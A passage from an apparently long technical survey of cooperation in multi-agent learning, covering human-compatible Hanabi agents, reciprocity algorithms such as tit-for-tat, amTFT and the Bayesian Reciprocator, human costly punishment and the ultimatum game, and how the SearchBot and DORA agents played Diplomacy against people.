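| **Anchored self-play** | Yes | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| **Ordinary self-play** | No | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| **Clone** | Yes | 2.12 | 3.31 |

The off-belief agent used no human data and still did best in the two-player game when the other methods had only the public set of human games. A best response to a clone scored higher, at 22.59, when the clone learned from the full collection of two-player games, which is about 54 times as large. The methods tested here therefore needed far more human data than the public set contains to beat off-belief learning with these partners. Fictitious co-play, which worked well with people in Overcooked, did much worse here even with 144 training partners. This fits the concern that a pool of self-play agents may not contain human conventions in a more complex game.

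Predicting people and cooperating with them were also different skills. Among the agents limited to the public data, the clone predicted human moves best but scored worst. Other-play's median score in the two-player game was 19 points, but its mean was only 13.91, which suggests that it usually worked well with these partners but sometimes failed completely.

Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model, without training it on Hanabi. In two-player games it averaged 5.4 points when the prompt described only the current position, and 9.9 when the prompt also explained the H-group conventions. In three-player games it averaged 14.4 without the conventions and 14.6 with them. Both scores were higher than any agent's in the table, though the off-belief agent had no three-player version. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each test instead of 1,000, and newer models may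 do much better.

The challenge is also limited because its partners are programs. Anchored self-play may have given them habits that people don't have, and the researchers had not yet tested the programs with human players. People can also agree on new conventions during a game, which off-belief learning does not attempt.

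## Reciprocity as a rule an agent can learn

Hanabi players share a score, so they never have to decide whether a partner deserves their help, but players in a social dilemma do. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can practise direct reciprocity by copying the other player's last move, as tit-for-tat does. In most other games, it is much harder to define what counts as returning a favour.

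### Tit-for-tat and the chance of another round

Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat program won two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. The second had 62 entries, many of them designed to counter tit-for-tat, according to the textbook chapter *direct reciprocity*. Axelrod attributed the program's success to four features, which Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) list in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*. It is nice (it starts by cooperating), clear (other players can understand it), provocable (it retaliates) and forgiving (it cooperates again once the other player does).

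Whether cooperating with tit-for-tat pays depends on how likely the game is to continue. Let w be the probability, after each round, that there will be another. Take the payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma above: 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Tit-for-tat remembers only one move, so its opponent has just three courses to compare:

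- Always cooperating earns 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).
- Always defecting earns 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w).
- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 + 0 + 5w² + 0 + … = 5/(1 − w²).

Cooperating is at least as good as constant defection if w, the chance of another round, is at least 1/2. It is at least as good as alternating if 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, or w ≥ 2/3. Tit-for-tat therefore sustains cooperation only if w is at least 2/3, which means an average of at least three rounds. If w is 0.6, cooperating earns 7.5, constant defection 6.5 and alternating 7.8.

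Alternating is more tempting because tit-for-tat forgives so quickly. A player who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 in the first round and loses 3 in the next, when tit-for-tat retaliates. The next round happens only with probability w, so the defection doesn't pay if 3w ≥ 2.

### What mistakes do to it

Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat, and Ann defects by accident. In the next round Ben copies her defection, while Ann copies Ben's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If the game goes on long enough, all four combinations of moves become equally common, however rare the mistakes are. Ann and Ben then each cooperate only half the time and average 2.25 points.

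Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with some probability q. The generosity has to be limited, because a player who defects once against it now loses only 3(1 − q) on average in the next round. Cooperation therefore holds only if

3w(1 − q) ≥ 2.

If the game almost certainly continues, q can be as high as 1/3. A single mistake then leads to two retaliations on average before one of the players forgives. If w is 0.9, q can't exceed 0.26, and if w is 2/3, q must be 0, so the players never forgive.

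Another rule, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a 1 or 0. If Ann and Ben both use it, an accidental defection leads to one round of mutual defection, and then both cooperate again. But the rule is easier to exploit, because it cooperates every other round against a constant defector. With the payoffs above, it also can't deter a single deliberate defection, which earns 5 and then 1. That is the same total as earning 3 twice by cooperating, and more of it comes in the first round.

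### Games in which no move is labelled "cooperate"

All these rules assume that a player can tell a cooperative move from a defection. Leibo and colleagues argue that in most real dilemmas, cooperation is a property of a whole policy and comes in degrees. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. A player hit twice leaves the game for a while, and the other gets all the apples. Firing gives no reward in itself, and a single shot may miss, so they classify policies by how often they fire. Policies below one threshold count as cooperative, those above a higher one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither.

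An agent cannot reciprocate here by copying the other player's last move, because stepping left in response to a step left is neither a favour nor a punishment.

Ordinary self-play doesn't solve the problem either. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, show this with a game called Coins, later used by other researchers. Two players move around a five-by-five grid where coins appear in two colours, one for each player. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2. Their combined score is highest if each takes only their own coins. Agents trained by self-play to maximise their own scores learned to take coins of both colours.

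Reciprocity is hard to learn partly because it requires memory. An agent that sees only the current board can't tell whether its partner has been stealing coins, so it can't reward restraint. Giving the agent a memory makes reciprocity possible, but constant defection by both players is still an equilibrium, and agents often learn to play it.

### Two policies and a switch

Lerer and Peysakhovich's solution, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), trains two policies through self-play. Agents learn a cooperative policy when each is rewarded with the sum of both players' scores, and a defecting policy when each maximises its own score. These policies replace the single cooperate and defect moves of ordinary tit-for-tat.

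During a game, amTFT starts with the cooperative policy and checks how much its partner gains by departing from it. If the partner takes action a in situation s, where the cooperative policy would have taken action c, the debit is

D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, c).

Here Q is the partner's expected total score if it takes that action and both players cooperate afterwards. The agent estimates the difference by simulating many continuations from each action. It adds up the debits, and once the total passes a threshold, it switches to the defecting policy for k turns. It chooses k so that the partner loses α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1. The agent then cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

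Suppose a stolen coin is worth 1 point to the partner, α is 2, and the partner loses 0.1 points in each turn of mutual defection. The punishment then lasts 21 turns, the shortest time in which the partner loses more than 2 points.

Because the debit measures gains, amTFT does not punish a partner for taking an unusual but equally harmless route to its own coin. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared amTFT with an agent called Grim, which defects forever after any action that differs from its own cooperative policy. The table shows the results in Coins. The second column gives how many fewer points a strategy earned against a defector than a defector earned against another defector. The third gives how much more the strategy's partner earned by always cooperating than by always defecting.

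| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Loss to a defector | Partner's reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| **Always defect** | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| **Grim** | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| **amTFT** | 63 | 16 | 33 |

Grim did no better than constant defection, presumably because two agents almost never agree on every step. amTFT kept most of the benefit of cooperation and was the only strategy against which an agent did better by cooperating than by defecting. It still lost 16 points to a defector, because it responds only after the other agent defects and it offers cooperation again after every punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last.

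The results were similar in a version of the video game Pong in which the scorer gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so the players do best together if neither scores. Cooperative agents learned to hit the ball gently back and forth. Against a defector, amTFT lost 1 point, while an agent that always cooperated lost 18.

In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new, purely selfish agent against a fixed partner. The agent learned to steal from a partner that always cooperated, but with amTFT it learned to take only its own coins, and both players scored more. This is a harder test than a match with a fixed defector because the learner could search for ways to cheat.

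The method requires the agent to know its partner's rewards and be able to simulate the game. The proof that a partner does best by cooperating also assumes that all cooperative policies are interchangeable and divide the total in the same way. If Austria and Turkey disagree about which of them should take Rumania, each may see the other's idea of cooperation as cheating.

### Matching how nice the others are

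Eccles and colleagues wanted an agent that could respond in degrees and learn what counts as nice while it plays. They train two kinds of agent together. The innovators care only about their own scores. The imitators also receive an extra reward for being as nice as the innovator, equal to

−(N_imitator − N_innovator)²,

where N is a running measure of an agent's niceness that gives recent actions more weight. Eccles and colleagues scale this reward before adding it to the imitator's score from the game. The penalty applies in both directions, so an imitator that is much nicer than the innovator loses reward too.

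In one version, the researchers define niceness by hand for each game. In the other, a neural network learns it by estimating how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers the score the imitator could expect in that situation. In Coins, the network gave an average value of −0.35 to taking the wrong coin and almost exactly zero to everything else. It also gave low values to steps towards the wrong coin, so it detected harm before it happened.

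Both versions did better than selfish agents in Coins, but neither came close to the near-perfect cooperation of amTFT. Eccles and colleagues think amTFT does better because its two distinct modes soon make the consequences of theft clear to a learning partner, while an imitator's gradual response is harder to learn from.

They designed their method for larger games and tested it in two, each with one innovator and four imitators. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river some distance away, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. The harm from greedy picking may therefore appear much later.

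Groups with imitators earned more than groups of selfish agents in both games. In Cleanup, the innovator periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, selfish agents stripped the trees so early that they picked apples, on average, a tenth of the way through the game, compared with halfway for perfectly even picking. Groups with imitators made the same mistake at first, then learned to spread their picking out.

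Two further experiments in Cleanup show that cooperation depended on how the imitators responded to the innovator. When Eccles and colleagues removed the reward for matching niceness and trained the imitators only to copy the innovator's typical moves, the group did no better than selfish agents. They also took an innovator that had learned to clean alongside imitators and continued training copies of it without them. The copies soon cleaned less, because cleaning no longer increased their own reward.

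The innovators were free to exploit the imitators throughout training, so their cooperation is some evidence that the imitators were hard to exploit. But the niceness network learns from the innovator's actions and is then used to score the imitator's, which works only if both have the same actions and payoffs. Eccles and colleagues say the method can't handle asymmetric games. In Diplomacy, for example, England needs fleets and Austria can hardly use them, so the two may need quite different actions to do each other an equal favour.

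### A running balance of influence

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, replace matching with something closer to bookkeeping. Their agents, called Reciprocators, estimate how much each player's action changes the other's expected score, compared with the average over the actions that player might have taken. Call the partner's influence on the Reciprocator I_in and the Reciprocator's influence on the partner I_out. The Reciprocator keeps a balance,

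B(t) = B(t − 1) + I_in − I_out,

and receives an extra reward of B(t − 1) · I_out in each step.

Suppose the balance is zero and the partner does something that makes the Reciprocator lose 2 points. The balance falls to −2. If the Reciprocator then harms the partner by 2 points, it gets an extra reward of (−2) · (−2) = 4, and the balance returns to zero. Further harm would earn no extra reward, so this incentive to retaliate ends. Favours work the same way with the signs reversed. The balance also lets the agent wait to repay, which is important in games where the opportunity may not come for some time.

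In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, two ordinary learning agents averaged −1.98. When an ordinary learner played a Reciprocator, the learner averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03. The Reciprocator also did fairly well against MFOS, a more sophisticated opponent that learns to steer a learner by playing against it many times, starting afresh each time. MFOS averaged −0.98 and the Reciprocator −1.06. MFOS did far more harm to an ordinary learner, averaging −0.65 to the learner's −1.88.

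In Coins, two Reciprocators learned to take mainly their own coins and averaged about 8 points per 32 steps. A Reciprocator using only standard reinforcement learning also got an ordinary learner to take more of its own coins.

One result shows a weakness in how the Reciprocator tracks its partner's influence. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where agents learned from sampled games, the Reciprocator first taught its partner to cooperate and then began to exploit it. When the partner responded by defecting more often, the Reciprocator went back to cooperating, and the cycle repeated. Zhou and colleagues explain that the agent measures influence against what it expects the partner to do. Once the partner cooperates every time, its cooperation matches the expectation and adds nothing to the balance.

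Reciprocators also need to see the full game state and everyone's rewards, and Zhou and colleagues set the weight of the extra reward by hand. They acknowledge that Coins may be too easy a test of memory, because an agent can often tell from the current board what the players have just done.

### Putting oneself in the partner's place

The newest of these methods does without the partner's rewards. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, have an agent estimate what its partner gains by asking what it would gain itself if the two swapped places. A separate network predicts how the partner will respond to each action. The agent then values an action at

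Q(own action, partner's action) + α · Q(partner's predicted response, own action).

The first term is the agent's own expected score. The second is calculated as if the agent made the partner's move and someone else made the agent's. Adding the second term produces a cooperative policy, and subtracting it produces one aimed at hurting the partner.

The cooperative policy alone is easy to exploit. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 4 for exploiting the other, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. When α is 1, the agent maximises the total of both players' payoffs. If the partner always defects, cooperating gives the agent 0 and the partner 4, a total of 4, while defecting gives each of them 1, a total of 2, so the agent keeps cooperating. In the experiment, it averaged 0.7 points a round against an ordinary selfish learner, which averaged 3.7.

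Morri and colleagues therefore add a switch based on the one in amTFT. At each step, the agent compares the value to itself of the partner's move with the value it would expect from a partner using its own cooperative policy. It adds up the shortfalls, never letting the total fall below zero. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again.

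They tested the switching agent against the selfish learner in three repeated games. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, the lower bidder gets the lower number plus 2, and the higher bidder gets the lower number minus 2. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2. The table gives the two players' combined score per round.

| Game | Best possible | Two selfish learners | Selfish learner with pre-trained switching agent | Selfish learner with switching agent that learned during play |
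|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| **Traveller's Dilemma** | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The result in the last column is the most impressive. This agent learned to cooperate and to punish while its partner was still learning to exploit it, whereas amTFT needs both its policies before the game starts.

Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup in which each player can also zap the other out of action for five rounds. A selfish learner and a switching agent together scored 16 on average, compared with 18 when the agent had only its cooperative policy and 14 for two selfish learners. These differences are within the margin of error, with only five runs of each. But the switching agent attempted about twice as many zaps as the cooperative one, and a zapped player can't clean the river.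 The switching agent responds to any shortfall in its own prospects, so it may punish a partner that is merely clumsy.

### Inferring what a partner values

Tit-for-tat and its descendants respond to what a partner did, or to how much it helped or hurt. People also care why. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, model this with an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It tries to infer whether its partner values other players, and values the partner in proportion to its confidence in the answer. If R_i is the agent's own payoff and R_j is player j's, it chooses the action that maximises

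U_i = R_i + Σ R_j · B_ij,

where the sum runs over the other players and B_ij is the agent's belief, from 0 to 1, that player j is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. With a belief of 1, the agent counts the partner's points like its own. With a belief of 0, it is selfish.

Suppose Bob can give up 1 point so that Alice gains 3. He does so if 3B is greater than 1, where B is his confidence in her, so B must be more than one third. The researchers start B at one half, which makes him generous to strangers.

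Bob updates his belief with Bayes' rule, allowing for mistakes. Say he initially gives a probability of 50% to Alice being a reciprocator, 25% to her being selfish and 25% to her being an altruist who helps everyone. Players do the opposite of what they intended 2.5% of the time. If Alice keeps her point when she could have helped him, the probability that she is a reciprocator falls to

0.5 · 0.025 / (0.5 · 0.025 + 0.25 · 0.975 + 0.25 · 0.025) ≈ 5%,

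and Bob stops helping her. But suppose they have cooperated for a long time, and Bob is 98% sure that she is a reciprocator, with 1% for each alternative. The same refusal then lowers his confidence only to 71%. He puts it down to a mistake and goes on giving. Generous tit-for-tat forgives both refusals with the same probability, whereas the Bayesian Reciprocator forgives an old friend and not a stranger.

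An agent also has to distinguish selfishness from retaliation. If Bob has just refused to help Alice, her refusal to help him may be justified, so Bob must consider what she believes about him. That could lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by having each pair of players track one shared set of beliefs, those an outsider would form after seeing everything both of them saw.

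The Bayesian Reciprocator was tested in simulated evolution, where players tend to copy those who earn more. In the first set of simulations, every interaction had a new set of options, costs and benefits. Tit-for-tat can't play such games because none of the options is labelled "cooperate". The Bayesian Reciprocator competed against altruists and purely selfish players, and became the most common type when pairs interacted at least three times. With nine interactions per pair, it remained the most common as long as fewer than about 30% of actions were mistakes.

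The same agent can also judge players by how they treat others, since watching an interaction gives it evidence too. When players met only once but everyone could watch, this agent again became the most common type. It was more sensitive to misperception in this setting, and selfish players took over when about 7.5% of observations were wrong.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator's opponents included tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay/lose-shift and a strategy designed for extortion. Cooperation among the simple rules broke down when more than about 10% of moves were mistakes, while the Bayesian Reciprocator coped with two to three times as many. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) also reports that inference helps cooperation evolve.

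The Bayesian Reciprocator usually identifies selfish players after a few interactions, so they can exploit it only briefly. But in these simulations, its list of possible player types exactly matched the types it could meet. A real opponent might be friendly until the last year of the game, or loyal only to stronger players, and an agent without that type on its list would misclassify the opponent.

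The agent values only the payoffs of players who follow its own rule, so once it is sure that Alice is an unconditional altruist, it stops valuing hers. In practice, it takes a long time to tell unconditional altruists from players who follow its rule, because both help at first.

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) casts some doubt on how much inference about a partner contributes to cooperation. Its agents give a fixed weight to their partner's payoff while learning how the partner behaves. Recognising a cooperative partner increased cooperation only modestly, and only when the agent's weight was near the point where cooperation begins. The weight mattered far more. These results are compatible with those of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, whose agent changes the weight as its beliefs change, but they suggest that knowing a partner's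 character is of little use to an agent unless it affects the weight the agent gives to the partner's payoff.

### Whom to blame in a group

Morri and colleagues study only two-player games because the agent then knows who hurt it and can direct its response at that player. Both can be difficult in a larger group.

Five players can each put 1 point into a common pot. The pot triples and the players share it equally, so a player gets back only 0.6 of each point they contribute. If all five contribute, each gains 2. Suppose Eve stops contributing, and Ann retaliates by stopping too.

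| | Eve | Ann | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All contribute** | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Eve stops** | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| **Ann stops as well** | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ann's retaliation takes 0.6 points from Eve and from each of the three innocent players. Ann gains 0.4 points, so to the others her retaliation looks exactly like free-riding. If they follow the same rule, they will punish Ann, and the pot will soon be empty. The players in this example can see who contributed, but in Cleanup each player sees only part of the map and may notice only that the apples have stopped growing.

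It can also be unclear what a cooperative player should do. Eccles and colleagues point out that in Cleanup, the best plan for the group has some players cleaning while others eat apples. If amTFT had learned a plan in which a particular player cleans, it would treat that player as a defector for eating, even if someone else cleaned instead. An agent that compares niceness by counting how often each player cleans has a similar problem whenever players divide the labour.

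In their own five-player experiments, the imitators don't have to work out whom to blame, because all four are set up to compare themselves only with the one innovator. If the innovator stops cleaning, the others will stop too, which gives it the influence of a leader. In a group without a leader, each player's example would influence the others much less. The imitators' retaliation also still hurts everyone, because none of them can withhold clean water from the innovator alone.

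The Reciprocator's measure of influence offers a way to divide blame. It estimates the difference one player's action made by changing that action while holding everyone else's fixed. But if the river is so dirty that one player's cleaning wouldn't bring the apples back, no individual's refusal to clean makes a difference, and nobody gets the blame for a failure that all of them caused. Zhou and colleagues tested only pairs of players.

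Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues include some three-player interactions, but each gift goes to one named player, so it is always clear who is being helped or refused help.

Diplomacy falls in between. Orders are public, and an attack or a support order has an obvious target, so Austria knows when Turkey has betrayed it and can attack Turkey without attacking anyone else. The side effects differ from those in the common pot because the seven scores add up to a constant, so whatever Turkey loses may well go to Russia instead of Austria. Stopping a player who is close to winning is more like cleaning the river, because everyone else benefits but each would rather that the others sent the armies, and it may be hard to say who failed to do their part.

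An agent also cannot use amTFT directly in Diplomacy, because amTFT's cooperative policy maximises the sum of the players' scores, and that sum is always one. Austria and Turkey could maximise their joint share instead, but the agent would have to choose which alliance to value before it had learned which players were trustworthy.

### Reciprocity among machines and among people

Agents using these five methods played only with other programs, so the experiments show that the rules can sustain cooperation, but not that people would respond to them the same way.

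The rules that work by teaching need a partner that learns as Eccles and colleagues' innovators and Zhou and colleagues' ordinary learners did, through small adjustments to a network over many games. A person may play an agent only once, and will try to work out its intentions long before the game ends. amTFT and the Bayesian Reciprocator are better suited to human partners because they respond fully within a single game.

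People may also disagree with an agent about what deserves a response. Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperation as maximising the total score, but note that people also care about how the total is divided and about the norms of the situation. Someone who takes an extra coin to catch up after an unlucky start may think this is fair, but amTFT adds it to the debit. Eccles and colleagues suggest that in games like Cleanup, conformity, in which everyone adjusts to what everyone else is doing, may describe people better than reciprocity towards one leader.

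The Bayesian Reciprocator comes closest to how people describe their own behaviour. It infers motives, judges early offences more harshly than later ones and is more lenient towards friends. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues based it on research into how people infer each other's beliefs and desires, but their simulations test whether such a rule could evolve, not whether people follow it.

*How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* found that accidental errors made people less cooperative with a partner that played strict tit-for-tat, and that a more generous partner reduced this effect. amTFT overlooks small debits, but when it punishes, it deliberately takes more than its partner gained. That taught a selfish program to leave the other player's coins alone, but a person who had taken one by mistake might conclude that the agent was hostile.

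## Human retaliation and fairness, and agents that fail to expect them

Some agents in the last section, such as amTFT, punish defection to make it unprofitable, so the punishment is wasted if it doesn't change what the partner does later. People also punish when they have nothing to gain, and they turn down money rather than accept an unfair share. An agent that expects everyone to maximise their own payoff will misjudge how people respond when it attacks them or makes them a poor offer.

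### Punishment at the punisher's expense

Some people will give up resources to reward cooperators or punish free-riders. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* calls this strong reciprocity. Unlike tit-for-tat, it doesn't depend on later repayment.

Much of the evidence comes from public goods games like the common pot in the last section, where each of five players gets back only 0.6 of every point they contribute. Conditional cooperators contribute to such a pot as long as others do. Suppose four of the players each contribute the group's average from the previous round, while Eve contributes nothing. The four start by contributing 1 point each, so the group averages 0.8. They then contribute 0.8 each in the second round, 0.64 in the third and 0.13 by the tenth, so cooperation collapses even though four of the five players were willing to cooperate.

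In this version of the game, the other four players can respond to Eve only by contributing less, which hurts everyone. Many experiments therefore let players pay to reduce a particular player's earnings. Suppose a player can spend 0.2 points to take 0.6 from Eve. Eve gains 0.4 by not contributing, so one fine makes free-riding unprofitable. If Eve contributes in the next round, the punisher gets 0.6 more from the pot, three times the cost of the fine. But the other three get the same benefit for free, so each player would rather someone else punished Eve. If the group breaks up after this round, the punisher loses 0.2 and gets nothing back.

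*Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators* reports that laboratory and field studies of repeated public goods games suggest most people will punish free riders at substantial cost to themselves, even when they are anonymous and gain neither money nor reputation. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that cooperation breaks down once free riders appear, but flourishes if players can punish them. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* reports that in some studies punishment even raised the average profit of all players over many rounds, despite its cost.

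Anger may motivate people to retaliate. *Evidence of an Alternative Currency for Altruism in Laboratory-Based Experiments* describes earlier research in which participants imagined a public goods game and felt more anger towards imaginary cheats than towards imaginary cooperators. Imagined games are weak evidence of what people feel in real ones, but anger would explain why people punish cheats they will never meet again. An angry player responds to what an agent has done, whether or not retaliating still benefits the player.

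Generosity doesn't always protect a player from punishment either. In *Justine Effect*, Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014) studied "antisocial punishment", in which players punish those who contribute the most. Their 118 participants played in groups of twelve and changed partners after every round.

### Why a selfish agent should make fair offers

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse offers they consider unfair. *The role of social cognition in decision making* treats these refusals as another form of costly punishment, since the responder gives up money to stop the proposer from getting any.

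If a responder refuses an offer of 1 out of 10 units, the responder loses 1 and the proposer loses 9. If the offer is 4, the responder loses 4 and the proposer loses 6. The less generous the offer, the less the responder gives up to punish it. The rejection rates below are invented to show how this affects the proposer.

| Offer | Chance of rejection | Proposer's share if accepted | Proposer's average |
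|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 80% | 9 | 1.8 |
| **2** | 55% | 8 | 3.6 |
| **3** | 25% | 7 | 5.25 |
| **4** | 5% | 6 | 5.7 |
| **5** | 0% | 5 | 5.0 |

An agent trained with payoff-maximisers would offer 1 and expect to keep 9. With these responders it would average 1.8, less than a third of what it could earn by offering 4. Offering 1 would be the better choice only if responders accepted it more than 63% of the time. Even a proposer with no interest in fairness does best by offering close to an equal split, so a generous offer doesn't show that the proposer is fair. A refusal is better evidence of a player's motives, because the responder gains nothing by refusing in a single game.

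Economists often model such a responder as averse to inequality. If the responder gets s of the 10 units and the proposer gets 10 − s, an offer below 5 is worth

s − α(10 − 2s)

to the responder. The term in brackets is how much more the proposer gets, and α measures how much the responder minds. Refusing is worth zero. If α is 0, the responder accepts any positive offer. If α is 0.5, the responder accepts only offers above 2.5, and if α is 1, only offers above 3.3. In a population with varied values of α, rejection becomes gradually less common as offers improve, as in the table.

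An agent trained only with partners who accept every offer can't learn that people refuse low ones, however long it trains. An agent that imitates people can learn how often they refuse, at least in situations its data cover. The game Diplomacy tests imitation in a more complicated setting. An attack on a neighbour is a little like a low offer, since the neighbour can accept the loss or use up armies on retaliation that may not be worth it.

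### How SearchBot plans a turn

SearchBot, which DORA played against, combines imitation of people with a search over the current turn. Gray and colleagues first trained an imitation policy, called the blueprint, on much the same human games that were later used to train the anchor for Diplodocus.

On each turn, the blueprint suggests likely sets of orders for every player, usually five for each unit the player controls. A player with eight units therefore gets 40 options. SearchBot then looks for an approximate equilibrium among these options with an algorithm called regret matching. It keeps a running total for each option, called its regret and written R(a), of how much better the player would have done with that option than with the policy it was following. In each round of the calculation, the player chooses option a with probability

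π(a) = max(0, R(a)) / Σ max(0, R(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the player's options. If Austria's regret is 3 for supporting Turkey and 1 for attacking it, Austria supports with probability 75%. Options with negative regret get no probability, and if none has positive regret, all are equally likely. After every player has drawn an option, the regrets change by

v(a) − Σ π(a′) v(a′),

where v(a) is the score the player could expect from option a, given what the others drew. SearchBot repeats this between 256 and 4,096 times, which takes roughly 2 to 20 minutes a turn.

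To estimate v(a), SearchBot simulates the orders and then lets the blueprint play for all seven powers, usually for two or three more turns. A value network, also trained on human games, then predicts the final scores. Against six copies of DipNet, the blueprint alone scored 20.2%, and adding search raised this to 51.1%.

SearchBot therefore anticipates retaliation only as far as its blueprint and value network do. SearchBot's simulated players, like Diplodocus's simulated neighbours, see only the latest orders, so they may retaliate right after an attack but can't hold a grudge for the rest of the game, as a person might.

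### Games with people

Gray and colleagues entered SearchBot anonymously in no-press games on webdiplomacy.net. Over 116 games, its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. It won 16 games, drew 43 and lost 57. It ranked 17th of 901 players under a rating system that adjusts for the strength of opponents. The researchers fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of play, so the results cover several versions of the agent.

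SearchBot averaged between 31% and 37% as Austria, Germany and Italy, while people average between 11% and 15% with these powers. Players consider these three difficult because they are in the middle of the board and require attention to how all the other players interact. An agent that could not predict how its neighbours would react should have struggled there. SearchBot scored below the human average only as Turkey, which is in a corner of the board, with 14.6% compared with 18.2%. However, SearchBot played each power only 14 to 19 times, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

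Gray and colleagues also invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses in three agents. They played 35 games against each agent, and in every game one of them faced six copies of it.

| Six copies of | Expert's average score |
|---|---|
| **DipNet** | 39.1% |
| **Blueprint** | 22.5% |
| **SearchBot** | 5.7% |

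Against SearchBot, the experts averaged 40% over five games as France and scored nothing in the other 30. Gray and colleagues conclude that experts could not exploit SearchBot even in repeated play. But each expert played alone against six copies of SearchBot, and the DORA experiments showed how badly an outsider can do in such a group. The low score may therefore partly reflect how well the copies worked together.

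A trained program found more to exploit. SearchBot was too slow to train against, so Gray and colleagues trained the program against a faster imitation. The program scored at least 42% against the imitation, compared with at least 54% against the blueprint. SearchBot is almost certainly harder to exploit than the imitation.

### Attacking the allies it needed

When one player is about to win, the others usually have to stop fighting each other and hold the leader back. Gray and colleagues found that SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players whose help it needed to do this.

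Suppose the leader has 16 supply centres, SearchBot has 8 and its ally has 10. If the game is drawn now, SearchBot scores 15.2% under sum-of-squares scoring. If it first takes a centre from its ally, it scores 19.4%. But if the attack breaks up the defence and the leader reaches 18 centres, SearchBot scores zero. The attack is therefore worthwhile only if it leaves the leader with less than about a 21% chance of winning. An agent that expects its ally to keep defending as before will underestimate that chance.

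Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of SearchBot's games for the researchers. In one, SearchBot played France and defended itself well for years. Around 1906 it needed to help Italy and stop attacking Germany, but it never did, and another player won. Goff thought SearchBot was largely to blame and gave its play 2 out of 10. In another game, SearchBot played Italy and kept switching between attacking Austria and leaving it alone. Goff gave that play 3 out of 10.

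Gray and colleagues offer three possible reasons for such attacks:

- The options SearchBot considers may not include any that would stop the leader. Players usually have many more units late in the game, so the list covers a smaller share of their possible orders.
- Late positions are more varied, so the human games contain relatively few examples of each kind.
- The network sees only the board and the latest orders, which may leave it unable to predict how players will behave after being attacked.

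They confirmed the first in some situations but did not test the third. SearchBot will miss saving orders that are not on the list, even if it predicts retaliation perfectly. A clearer test would add those orders to the list and check whether SearchBot chose them.

The scoring may also have contributed. Most games on the website used draw-size scoring, but SearchBot had learned to maximise its sum-of-squares score, which gives a player more reason to take a centre from an ally. Goff also suspected a problem with SearchBot's reward.

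Human players make the same mistake. In the game that Goff rated 10 out of 10, SearchBot played England and had already reached 15 centres when the human playing Turkey attacked Italy instead of helping to stop SearchBot. SearchBot went on to win, and Goff called Turkey's play "inexcusable". The blueprint learned from human games, so it may have picked up some of this behaviour from them.

### Playing as if nobody bears a grudge

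The experts criticised DORA more directly. In the blind expert review organised by Bakhtin and colleagues, Expert 1 said that DORA "doesn't seem to understand or account for vindictiveness", which the expert contrasted with always playing the best move. Expert 1 also singled out a game in which DORA, playing France, attacked Italy, its only ally. Expert 3, who had seen different games, complained that DORA attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it.

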